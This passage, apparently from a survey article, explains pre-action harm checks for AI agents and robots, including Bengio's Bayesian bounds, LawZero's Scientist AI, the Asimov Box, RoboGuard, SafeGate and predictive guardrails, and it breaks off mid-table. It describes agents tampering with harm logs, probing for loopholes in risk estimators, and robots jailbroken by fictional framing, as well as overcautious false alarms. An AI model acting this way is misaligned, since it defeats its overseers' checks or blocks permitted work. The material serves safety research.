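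If the posteriors are accurate, the average is correct, and about 5.3% of such deletions will do harm. But if the "drafts" hypothesis is true, this deletion has a 50% chance of destroying the colleague's work, so 0.053 is not an upper bound on the probability of harm.

New evidence changes the weights. Suppose the agent looks inside the folder and finds a file that somebody edited by hand an hour ago. If the probability of finding such a file is 1% under "cache", 5% under "shared" and 60% under "drafts", the posteriors become 9%, 13% and 78%. The average is now 39%, so both gates block the action.

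### The bound for independent data

Proposition 3.3 in the paper covers data that consist of independent draws from one fixed distribution. Let τ* be the true theory, x the situation together with the proposed action, and τ̃ the cautious theory. After enough observations,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D)

The cautious theory does not underestimate the true probability of harm. The true theory must be on the system's list with a prior above zero. The list may be infinite but must be countable, and no two theories on it may make identical predictions about the data.

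The proof uses the fact that, with enough independent data, the true theory ends up with the largest posterior. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior and harm estimate, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its posterior is no larger than the true theory's, its harm estimate is at least as large.

The proposition does not specify how many observations are enough, and before that point the bound can fail. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of only 0.02 and gives a 90% chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 0.5 and gives 5%. Multiplying each posterior by its chance of harm gives 0.018 for the true theory and 0.025 for the rival, so the gate uses the rival's 5% and allows an action that has a 90% chance of causing harm. The system cannot check whether it has passed that point, because doing so would require identifying the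 true theory.

### The bound for dependent data

An agent's data are rarely independent, since its actions determine what it sees next. If it never opens the folder, it may never learn what is inside, and the true theory may never become the most probable one. Proposition 4.5 drops the assumption of independence and relies on the weaker fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

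Bengio and colleagues explain this with an imaginary stock whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. On average, the price never rises. The chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20, because otherwise investors could expect a profit by buying and waiting. So with probability at least 95%, the posterior never drops below a twentieth of the prior.

The check ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

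P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) among the kept theories

This holds from the first observation onwards, even if some theories make identical predictions. In the folder example, α = 0.05 keeps all three theories, so the gate uses the highest estimate, 0.5, and blocks the deletion. With α = 0.15, "drafts" drops out because its posterior is 0.1. The highest remaining estimate is 0.01, so the deletion runs.

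To be sure that α is small enough, a designer needs a lower limit on the prior of a theory she cannot identify. If that prior is one in a thousand and she wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005. The check may then keep up to about 20,000 theories, any one of which can block an action.

Caution can therefore cause false alarms that evidence is slow to remove. Suppose the agent instead finds only files that a browser created. This finding has a probability of 90% under "cache" and "shared" and 5% under "drafts". The posterior of "drafts" falls to 0.6%, and so does the average chance of harm. But "drafts" still has the largest product, so the gate built on the first bound still uses 0.5 and refuses. Bengio and colleagues add that some simple theories might treat harmless actions as harmful and stay consistent with the data no matter how much arrives. They list limiting this overcaution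 as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

### An experiment in which reward causes harm

The paper tests the bounds on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each episode offers ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an action's reward is the number of paying features it has, plus random noise. The agent has one theory for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and all the theories start with equal priors.

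If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most profitable actions are therefore the most likely to kill the agent. Bengio and colleagues chose this to imitate cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the gate rejects all ten actions. They ran 10,000 episodes with several thresholds for each of four gates.

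| Estimate that the gate uses | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| Harm under the true theory, which a real system would not know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones; usually less reward than with the true theory |
| Cautious theory, from the independent-data bound | About as conservative as the gate below with α near 0 |
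| Highest among kept theories, from the dependent-data bound | With α near 0, few deaths and little reward; with α near 1, frequent deaths |

Even perfect knowledge of the risks did not prevent deaths at a threshold of 0.1, because the threshold applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has about a 93% chance of dying. Raising α let the agent take more risks and earn more reward, but at a threshold of 0.1 and high α, it died so early that its reward began to fall.

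With medium values of α, the gate based on the dependent-data bound performed much like the simple average. Sometimes it had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. So the experiment shows that α controls how cautious the gate is, but not that the cautious bound gives a better trade-off than averaging.

A second test measured how often the highest estimate among the kept theories was a true upper limit on the probability of harm. With 1,024 equal priors and α = 0.0001, the theorem guarantees this about 90% of the time. As α increases, the theorem soon guarantees nothing, yet the estimate still exceeded the true probability far more often than the theorem requires. However, this good overall figure came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the dangerous kind for which a gate's estimates must be right, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

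The bandit also meets conditions that real systems may not. The true theory is certain to be on the list, a computer can go through all 1,024 theories, and a formula defines harm.

### If no theory on the list is true

The system can underestimate harm when the true theory is not among those it considers. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, one with 60% heads and one with 40%. Bengio and colleagues prove that in a case like this the posterior swings between the two theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty about each in turn. Now suppose heads counts as harm. However many times the coin is tossed, the posterior of the 60% theory will keep falling below 0.4. Whenever it does, the cautious theory is the 40% one, and its estimate is lower than the true probability of 50%.

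*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note, makes this its main criticism. To know that the true theory is on the list, a developer has to know that the system can model the world correctly in every detail relevant to harm. That knowledge is a large part of what she wanted from the guarantee, so the note concludes that the guarantee and its main condition are circular. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its rule against text written with a language model, but anyone can check the note's central point against the paper's proofs.

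A developer can make the list longer without knowing which theory is true, so "circular" is too strong. But if she spreads the prior evenly over a million theories instead of a thousand, α has to be a thousand times smaller, and more theories can block an action. She could even include every possible computer program. A common prior for such a list halves the weight for each extra bit of program length, so a true theory of 1,000 bits gets a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The guarantee would still hold, but the gate would have to account for almost every imaginable danger.

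A longer list also makes the posterior harder to compute. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 theories, and forty give about a trillion. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate posteriors, to keep the check fast during use. For the dependent-data bound, the system must also find out which theories to keep, and they say this is much harder than estimating the posterior alone. They hope partial theories will be enough, much as people imagine short stories about what could go wrong before they take a risk.

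The theorems assume exact posteriors, but a neural network will make errors. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, and they leave the question open. This is another instance of the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem.

The theories can also differ on what counts as harm, not only on the facts. If a user asks the agent to protect her work, one reading might cover only finished papers and another every file she has touched. The cautious theory could be the one with the stricter reading, so the check would not rely on a convenient interpretation. Turning ordinary sentences into variables with probabilities is another of the paper's open problems.

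### Tampering with the record of harm

The system learns about harm from records, and an agent may be able to change them. Suppose a hospital logs every injury its robots cause. One theory predicts injuries, and another predicts log entries about injuries. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of evidence can favour either, and the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

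If a robot then injures somebody and deletes the entry, the log-entry theory explains the data better. Say that the empty log had a probability of 1% under the injury theory and 99% under the log-entry theory. If the two started with equal weight, the odds are now 99 to 1 against the theory that cares about people. (Under that theory the deleted entry was a failure to record harm. Under the other, nothing harmful happened.)

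A small α offers some protection before the first deletion, because the check very probably keeps both theories as long as the log has never failed. If the injury theory also counts tampering as harm, and the check predicts that an action will corrupt the log, the gate can block the first attempt and, as long as none has succeeded, every later one. After one successful deletion, the injury theory may lose so much weight that the check drops it.

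### A predictor without goals

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a system that could supply such probabilities. LawZero launched on 3 June 2025, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Bengio calls the planned system the *Scientist AI* and, in *Introducing LawZero*, describes it as memoryless and without agency. Given some statements, it would return the probability of another. One intended use is to supply the harm estimates for a gate on somebody else's agent.

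A harm check with its own goals could give a low probability of harm for an action whose result it preferred. This matters more as the check becomes more capable, and TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He therefore wants the guardrail to be like a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

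*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces unwanted goals to two parts of current training: language models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward answers for the reactions they produce. The Scientist AI design changes both parts of this training.

A process called *contextualization* labels the training data so that the Predictor does not simply imitate what people write. If a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth accelerates upward, the data record that the society made this claim in 2025. The claim becomes a hypothesis, which the Predictor can judge to be almost certainly false. Only measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the data as facts. When asked about future harm, the Predictor therefore estimates what would happen in the world rather than what a person would write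 in reply.

Training must be *consequence-invariant* so that it doesn't reward influence. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects of its answers. The Predictor may still predict those effects. Separate code, which people can audit and which must pass the gate, carries out any actions, such as web searches.

### The formal safety case

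LawZero released this safety case in the summer of 2026. The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind the gate would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. It sorts all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the correct posterior. Within each narrow band of loss, some share of randomly initialised Predictors is dangerous. Let R be the largest such share in any band, and let C be the most by which training can multiply a band's share. Then at every step of training,

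P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof only adds up the bands, so the case for safety depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

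The paper argues that R is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In its example, a gate watches a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 healthy users takes 100 wrongly approved replies per user. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and errors are independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000. The paper presents this as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. But if one misconception, such as treating every gentle message as harmless, causes all 10,000 errors, then one Predictor in 100 could be dangerous. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous Predictors can also stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

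The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal favoring dangerous Predictors. This is plausible, but it doesn't account for accidental connections between what training rewards and what is dangerous. The theorem simply requires C to limit these connections.

The safety case also uses a different gate from the one in the 2024 paper. It uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior average instead of a cautious theory. The gate compares the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) if the system answers with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. In the folder example, suppose leaving the folder alone carries a 0.1% chance of harm. Deleting it raises the average to 5.3%, an increase of about 4 in log-odds, so the gate refuses if its threshold is 4 or lower. The designer has to supply the caution through the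 threshold. The comparison also assumes that withholding is safe, and the paper says that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis.

If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and these increases added up, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%. The paper therefore assumes separately that the whole series of approved answers is safe when the Predictor is perfect. It excludes honest mistakes from too little data or computation, misuse by people, and the safety of agents that developers build around the Predictor. It also does not settle which harms to specify. The paper says that a specification that could withstand an agent's attempts to get round it would arguably already solve the alignment problem.

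### Objections to a predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues answer several objections, including that a system trained to predict well may learn to make the world more predictable. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. Any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself come true, so a Predictor could steer the number towards a chosen value while remaining accurate. A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat mirror-image futures alike, so it cannot pull the number towards 5 from both sides. It could still pull the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The design also requires this symmetry of the training process, but a partly trained Predictor may break it.

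Following the rule may also be hard for an organisation that sells its system. Developers usually keep the version that does best with customers, which here would mean selecting a Predictor for its consequences. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add observations made after release to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

Another objection is that a network might hold knowledge or goals that never show in its answers. The Scientist AI must express the hypotheses it reasons with as sentences, and the Predictor gives each a probability, so an auditor can inspect them. According to the paper, this solves only part of the problem, because some of what the network represents may not be expressible in sentences.

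*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that anyone can give the finished Predictor goals by adding software around it. Training cannot prevent this, so the note treats it as a matter of governance. The safety case acknowledges that its guarantees do not stop people from using the Predictor inside an agent. This limits what the design achieves overall, but it does not weaken the case for a harm check without goals, as long as the operator uses the Predictor only as a check.

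### What LawZero has built

TRT World reported that LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). It had not decided on a final product, but its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that attaches to existing models. One of its vice-presidents hoped to work with AI companies such as Cohere.

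LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems and claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor, since more accurate estimates of harm reduce both misses and false alarms. But there is still a trade-off between safety and getting the task done, as the bandit experiment clearly showed.

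The same announcement describes the safety case as a formal argument that depends on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. Much of the system still has to be built. The paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. It also says the Scientist AI does not start from an existing language model. Fine-tuning such a model could provide evidence about the approach, but a guardrail built that way would not meet the conditions of the safety case.

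LawZero's research page describes an experiment on whether language models detect disturbances to their internal activity, a non-technical overview of the Scientist AI, and an earlier paper on the dangers of agents. It lists no test of the harm check on a real agent, and the safety case leaves its empirical validation to future work.

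## A separate checking computer for robots

LawZero hopes to train its harm check in a way that keeps it free of an agent's goals. A group at Princeton University wants to use hardware instead, placing a separate unit between a robot's language model and its motors. Glaser, Bodrova and Silver presented the design in April 2026 in *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*.

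In many recent robots, a language model turns the user's order into a sequence of commands, and the motors carry them out. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, control of a real robot arm and tried five tasks, once each. On request, the arm drew a Nazi flag and wrote a line of profanity on a whiteboard. Two other orders sounded harmless but could damage electronics. One was to wipe an object, which was a bare memory module, with a wet tissue. The other was to carry a cup of water across the workspace, on a path that passed over another module. The paper reports that the failures found in simulation also caused physical damage on the real arm. With only one trial per task, it can show that this happens but can't estimate how often.

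### What the box borrows from nuclear verification

Inspectors verifying a disarmament treaty may need to confirm that a container holds a warhead, while the host country wants to keep the warhead's design secret. Glaser and his co-authors use the Trusted Radiation Identification System as their model. It has a "red" side and a "black" side, and the host and the inspectors provide complementary parts. The measurement stays behind a barrier, and the inspectors learn only the result.

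In the Asimov Box, the black side is the robot's language model, which takes the user's request and generates commands meant to be helpful. It sends them over a one-way link to the red side, which holds the rules and never receives the user's request. The red side checks the commands, sometimes changes them, and sends them to the motors.

Unlike the warhead barrier, which protects secrets, the robot's barrier protects the red side from persuasion. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) mentions a test in which researchers presented a dangerous delivery order as fiction, and the robot's language model accepted it despite the manufacturer's guardrails. A second language model that read the same order might also accept it, so the red side would receive only the movements, such as picking up the object, walking to the door and putting the object down.

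The one-way link also makes it harder for the language model to search for a plan that the check would wrongly allow, because the red side returns no verdict. The model may still detect through the robot's camera that nothing has moved and propose another plan.

However, the separation also removes information that would help the check. Carrying a bottle of bleach to the bathroom is reasonable if the user wants to clean the sink, but not if she has just said her toddler is thirsty. The commands are the same in both cases, so the red side has to detect the toddler independently to tell them apart.

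The group is concerned about dual use, meaning the use of civilian robots for harmful purposes. It cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who theorize that states find it hardest to agree on limits when a technology is spread throughout the economy and its military and civilian versions look alike. General-purpose robots may soon meet both conditions, which is a reason to build the limit into the robot itself.

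### KnowDanger and the metal cube

The box's checking procedure is called *KnowDanger*. It works as follows:

1. The robot's language model turns the user's request into a plan.
2. The checker examines the plan. If the plan is safe and the checker is certain of this, the robot carries it out.
3. If the plan is unsafe, or the checker has no way to verify it, the checker silently drops it.
4. If the checker is uncertain, it chooses a physical test. The robot runs the test, the checker updates its description of the scene, and the plan goes back to step 2.

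In the demonstration, a user tells Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to put a metal cube in a shipping container. The cube may be aluminium or uranium, and a Geiger counter and a scale are available. The plan is the same for either metal, so it is impossible to tell whether the plan is safe by rereading it.

KnowDanger first has to detect when it is uncertain. It uses *conformal prediction*, which gives a list of possible answers instead of a single guess. Suppose the designers show the system 99 objects whose material they know, and record the probability it gives to the correct material each time. They choose a cutoff, say 0.15, that 90 of the 99 probabilities reach. For a new object, the system lists every material it gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the new object comes from the same mix as the 99, the list has at least a 90% chance of including the correct material.

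Suppose the system gives the cube scores of 0.75 for aluminium, 0.20 for uranium and 0.05 for steel. Its list is then "aluminium, uranium", and the checker is uncertain because the two materials call for different decisions. An earlier system called KnowNo would ask a person for help. That makes little sense if the person may be the one trying to misuse the robot, so KnowDanger can have the robot test the cube instead.

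The checker chooses tests by their *value of information*, an idea from decision theory. A test is worth running only if its result might change the decision and the expected benefit of that change exceeds the loss from running the test. Suppose, for illustration, that loading uranium causes a loss of 1,000 and refusing to load a harmless cube causes a loss of 10. With a 20% chance that the cube is uranium, loading has an expected loss of 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.80 × 10 = 8, so the checker would refuse without a test. A perfect test would change that decision in the 80% of cases where the cube is harmless, avoiding a loss of 10 each time, so its expected benefit is 8. The checker should therefore use a Geiger counter if doing so adds a loss of 1, but not a laboratory analysis that adds a loss of 20. Another photograph from the same angle would be worth almost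 nothing because it would not change the decision.

In this example, the test's only benefit is preventing a false alarm, because a cautious checker would have refused without it. The scale could also distinguish aluminium from uranium, since a solid aluminium cube with 5-centimetre sides weighs about 0.34 kilograms and a uranium one about 2.4. But a tungsten cube weighs almost the same as a uranium one, so a checker with only a scale would refuse harmless tungsten. The Geiger counter can distinguish tungsten from uranium.

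The 90% guarantee has two weaknesses. It is an average over all objects, so if only one cube in a thousand were uranium, a system that never listed uranium could be right 99.9% of the time. It also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and a hostile user can choose objects that do not. The designers could reduce the first weakness by calibrating separately on dangerous objects.

A step that KnowDanger takes from a method called IntroPlan may make this worse. The step compares the listed answers with a knowledge base and keeps the reasonable ones, which avoids many pointless tests. But aluminium is a far more reasonable guess than uranium for a grey metal cube, so if the checker applied this step too readily, it would discard uranium before any test could detect it.

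Glaser and colleagues have published a design and the cube demonstration, but no rates of misses or false alarms. This evidence does not establish the claim by Princeton's Program on Science & Global Security that the box is "a robust defense against misuse". Princeton's Keller Center, which chose the project for funding, describes the aim as developing a prototype.

### RoboGuard's rules for each scene

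RoboGuard, an earlier check for robots controlled by language models, has published test results. It starts from general safety rules that a person has written (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). A trusted language model applies these rules to the robot's current surroundings and writes them as constraints in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements such as "always", "never" and "not until". Ordinary software then compares the robot's plan with the constraints.

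Suppose one rule forbids blocking emergency exits, and the robot's map labels door 3 as a fire exit. The constraint for this scene might be "never put an object down at door 3". The plan "fetch the box, go to door 3, put down the box" breaks this constraint at the last step. A fixed list of forbidden commands would not work, because putting down a box is harmless almost everywhere else.

If the plan breaks a constraint, RoboGuard is meant to find a safe plan that keeps as much as possible of what the user wanted. But the published algorithm replaces a failing plan with one that only has to satisfy the safety constraints. In the example, the robot would leave door 3 clear but might not move the box.

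The simulation tests used requests designed to get harmful plans past the robot's language model. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%, or to 5.2% in the hardest test. Ravichandran and colleagues report that the check did not reduce performance on safe plans. Each check uses one query to a language model and about 4,330 tokens (pieces of words).

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on repairing plans. Its verifier checks each plan against a formal database of hazards and sends the planner a description of any fault, such as a metal pot in a running microwave, which could cause sparks. The planner then revises the plan. In the paper's tests on household tasks, the system took no hazardous actions and achieved 77.3% of the goal conditions, with an average of only 1.1 corrections.

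Such explanations let the planner repair a harmless task instead of abandoning it. But they also show the planner which detail triggered the alarm, which makes the nearest unblocked strategy easier to find. The Asimov Box gives no explanations because its design treats the user as untrusted, so it loses this chance for repair. Which approach is better depends on whether honest mistakes or deliberate misuse cause more harm.

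### Checking the command and then the plan

*SafeGate* checks the user's command before a plan exists (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*). A language model looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that would remain after the task is finished. It examines the command alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. Fixed code matches each hazard to a template of safety conditions and authorises the command, rejects it or asks for more information.

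For an authorised command, the system turns the templates into a contract, which is a set of conditions. Some must hold throughout, some must hold before a particular action, and some require an immediate halt. A verifier then goes through the plan symbolically, updating a list of facts after each step, such as what the robot is holding, which objects are hot and how far away people are. If the contract requires the robot to stay a metre away from children while holding something hot, a plan to carry hot coffee to a child fails at the step where the robot reaches the child. The planner gets a limited number of attempts to repair a failed plan before the system rejects the command.

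The tests cover command screening, using 100 unsafe commands, 83 safe ones and a set of ambiguous ones. A command counts as blocked if the system rejects it or asks a question.

| System | Misses among 100 unsafe commands | False alarms among 83 safe commands |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o with safety instructions | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with safety instructions | 0 | 73 |
| SELP, a planner with logical constraints | 26 | 12 |
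| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

No misses in 100 commands is a good result, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. Six false alarms in 83 is about 7%, so a household robot that received 50 similar harmless commands a day would raise false alarms on three or four of them. SafeGate asked for more information on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, where asking was the right response. GPT-4o asked on 91% of them, but it also asked on nearly half of the safe ones.

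RoboGuard's 39 misses look very different from the 2.3% in its own tests, but the two tests measure different things. RoboGuard was designed to compare a plan with rules for a mapped scene, while Obi and colleagues gave it commands and scene descriptions, many with hazards that no written rule mentioned. One example is an order to take a bottle from the fridge to a person in the bedroom, without saying what the bottle contains. Obi and colleagues also compiled the benchmark and wrote SafeGate's first templates, which probably favours their system. Still, the result shows that a low miss rate on one set of dangers is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

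For the later stages, including the symbolic check of the plan, the paper reports only qualitative results from experiments with a real robot. The verifier has the same weakness as Weld and Etzioni's planner, because its list of facts is only as good as the descriptions of the robot's actions.

### Wrong perceptions, moving scenes and unsafe stops

A plan can pass any of these checks because the robot has misread the scene. If the map labels a fire exit as a cupboard, RoboGuard writes no constraint for the exit. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass uncertain. It also describes a gripper that closes without securing a cup. A symbolic check would record the cup as held, and every later step would depend on that mistake. KnowDanger's physical tests address this problem directly, but only when the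 checker detects its own uncertainty.

The scene may also change after the check. Gao and colleagues note that the robot's surroundings keep moving while it senses and computes, so a suitable target can be out of date before the robot acts. During a two-second check, a person walking at normal speed covers nearly three metres. SafeGate therefore tests its contract again before and after every action. But a single action such as "carry the pan to the table" can take much longer than two seconds, and the scene can change while it is under way. For this reason, the Bristol consequence engine repeated its predictions every half second.

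When a check finds danger during a task, the robot usually stops. Alexander Robey, one of RoboGuard's designers, told Penn Engineering that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough in the past because engineers could anticipate most risks. A robot that works among people can still be dangerous when it stops, for example if it is holding a pan of hot oil above a child.

SafeGate's monitor blocks every further action after a halt so that the planner cannot override the check to pursue its objective. This also prevents the robot from putting down a pan it is holding. KnowDanger's silent drop could have a similar effect if it cancelled the second half of a task the robot had already begun.

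Stopping a robot partway through a task can still leave people in danger. In one test in *RoboSafe* (2025), a robot arm was told to pick up a knife and swing it wildly. The guardrail stopped the arm after it had picked up the knife. *RoboSafe* counts this as preventing the hazard, but although the stop prevented the swinging, the arm was still holding the knife. In another test, the arm was told to lift a wooden cube and throw it down where it might hit a person lying below. The arm held objects with a pump, so an emergency stop that cut the pump's power while the cube was in the air could have dropped it on the person.

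A designer could treat stopping as one more action to check, as the consequence engine did when it scored standing still. The gate would then compare stopping with backing away or lowering the knife to the table. It would have to predict the outcome of each action while the robot was still holding the knife.

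## Language-model agents that predict harm before acting

The Bristol consequence engine predicted each action's outcome with a physics simulator. Nobody has such a simulator for most office work, so several systems of 2026 ask a language model to predict the outcome in words. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, give the example of an agent that has to publish a summary report. The rules forbid releasing personal identifiers, and the draft still contains some. A predictive guardrail with a gate would work like this:

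1. The agent proposes an action, here publishing the draft.
2. A language model receives the proposal, the history of the task and the safety rules. It predicts what the action would lead to, names any rule it would break and gives a risk score, say 0.9.
3. Software compares the score with a threshold, say 0.7. Because the score is higher, the draft stays unpublished and the agent receives the forecast with a request to try something else.
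4. The agent proposes publishing a version without the identifiers, and the check starts again.

An advisory version leaves out the threshold in step 3 and only shows the agent the forecast.

The same language model predicts the consequences and interprets the rules, so one misunderstanding can spoil both factors in the estimate of harm.

*SafePred* (2026) applies this design to agents that operate a computer, using the forecasts to correct the next step and to revise the plan for the whole task. The paper tests a prototype on OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks that includes deliberate misuse and planted instructions, and on WASP, which plants malicious instructions in web pages. It reports safety of over 97.6% on both, and task performance on WASP that was 21.4% better than with checks that react only to the present step. SeerGuard, a similar system for agents that operate phones, screens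 the user's instruction as well as each action. SafeMCP can take tools away from the agent before it acts.

These are the developers' own results, and they measure only how the whole system behaves. They cannot show whether the forecasts were right or whether the forecasts' content made the agent safer.

### Advice, gates and unfinished tasks

Zhao and colleagues separated these questions by running the same agents under three conditions: without predictions, with a forecasting tool that the agent could consult or ignore, and with a gate that checked proposed actions before they ran. Four models served as agents, and each normally made its own forecasts in a separate call. The usual permissions and tool restrictions stayed in place throughout.

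One environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital office workflows. Its safety score falls when an agent oversteps limits on tools, resources or the flow of information, and its completion score includes partial credit for unfinished work. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the table lists safety first.

| Agent's model | No prediction | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
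| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The gate raised the safety score of every model. GLM gained the most, about 10 points, but its completion score fell by more than 8 points. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since Qwen without predictions scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of runs. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is therefore doubtful, but the other three models' gains are probably real.

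Advice helped much less, and it made Qwen and GLM slightly less safe. The agents consulted the tool in only 25% to 47% of the office tasks. When they did, they changed the next action about nine times in ten, but the change corrected an unsafe action in at most 20% of the recorded cases, and in none for GPT-5.6-Terra. In one run, an agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report. It took the risk score of zero as confirmation of its plan and filed the report as drafted, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

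The second environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks such as cleaning a fan or pouring water. Here the gate helped one model out of four.

| Agent's model | Tasks completed, no prediction | Completed safely, no prediction | Tasks completed, gate | Completed safely, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.6% | 23.0% | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 96.2% | 20.4% | 92.6% | 33.0% |
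| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98.7% | 28.3% | 94.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 97.5% | 27.5% | 94.0% | 26.0% |

"Completed safely" counts only runs in which the benchmark could confirm both success and safety, so the true figures may be higher. Excluding the runs it could not judge, GPT-5.6-Terra does slightly better with the gate than without it. With the forecasting tool available for advice, the model's safe completions in the household tasks fell from 27.5% to 22.0%, even though it never consulted the tool. This suggests how much the results vary by chance, so its 1.5-point drop with the gate means little. GLM's 7-point drop is harder to dismiss, but the safest reading is that the gate gave no consistent benefit in the household tasks.

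The gate also used far more tokens. An office task took about 135,000 tokens without predictions and 850,000 with the gate, or 6.3 times as many. On household tasks, the gate increased token use by a factor of 3.2. Each check resends the history and the rules, and each refusal leads to another proposal and another check. *DreamGuard* (2026) identifies this overhead per action as a weakness of existing systems that look ahead with a language model. A smaller forecaster could reduce it. *SafePred* reports that SafePred-8B, a forecaster trained on 1,500 samples, was about as safe as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

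### Forecasts that miss the risky step

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves by showing seven models the beginning of recordings of agents at work and asking whether a particular action in the rest of the recording would be risky. The action was either the agent's next one or a later one, up to the sixth in office tasks and the third in household tasks.

Many models had high accuracy but low *recall*, which is the share of risky actions that a model flags. The two can differ widely because most actions are harmless. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a model flags 4 of those and 2 of the harmless ones. It is right about 92 actions, so its accuracy is 92%, but its recall is only 40%, and a gate that relied on it would let six of the ten risky actions through. A developer who chose the most accurate model might therefore get one that rarely flags anything. Even when models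 flagged a risk, they often failed to name the rule at stake.

For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action, though not always steadily. Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model trained to simulate agents' environments, lost comparatively little recall when it judged later actions directly. Giving a forecaster the full rules of the task could improve recall, but asking it to work through the intermediate steps did not reliably help.

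Part of this decline comes from the way the test works. Suppose the agent inspects an internal report, drafts a summary, publishes it with the identifiers, and then acknowledges the result. The correct answers for the four steps are no, no, yes, no. A model that correctly predicts the harmful publication but places it one step too late would miss the third action and raise a false alarm on the fourth. The model also has to predict which action the agent will choose, and the recording contains only one of the possible continuations. A gate before the first step might not need to predict exactly when harm will occur, but it does need to detect that harm is likely. Low recall on the next action would therefore be a serious fault, even if errors on later actions are excused.

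### Why corrupted forecasts still changed behaviour

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts while the gate was running. If an agent becomes safer because it understands the predicted danger, spoiling the prediction should remove the benefit. These are the office results for Qwen3.5-27B:

| What the gate and agent received | Safety | Completion |
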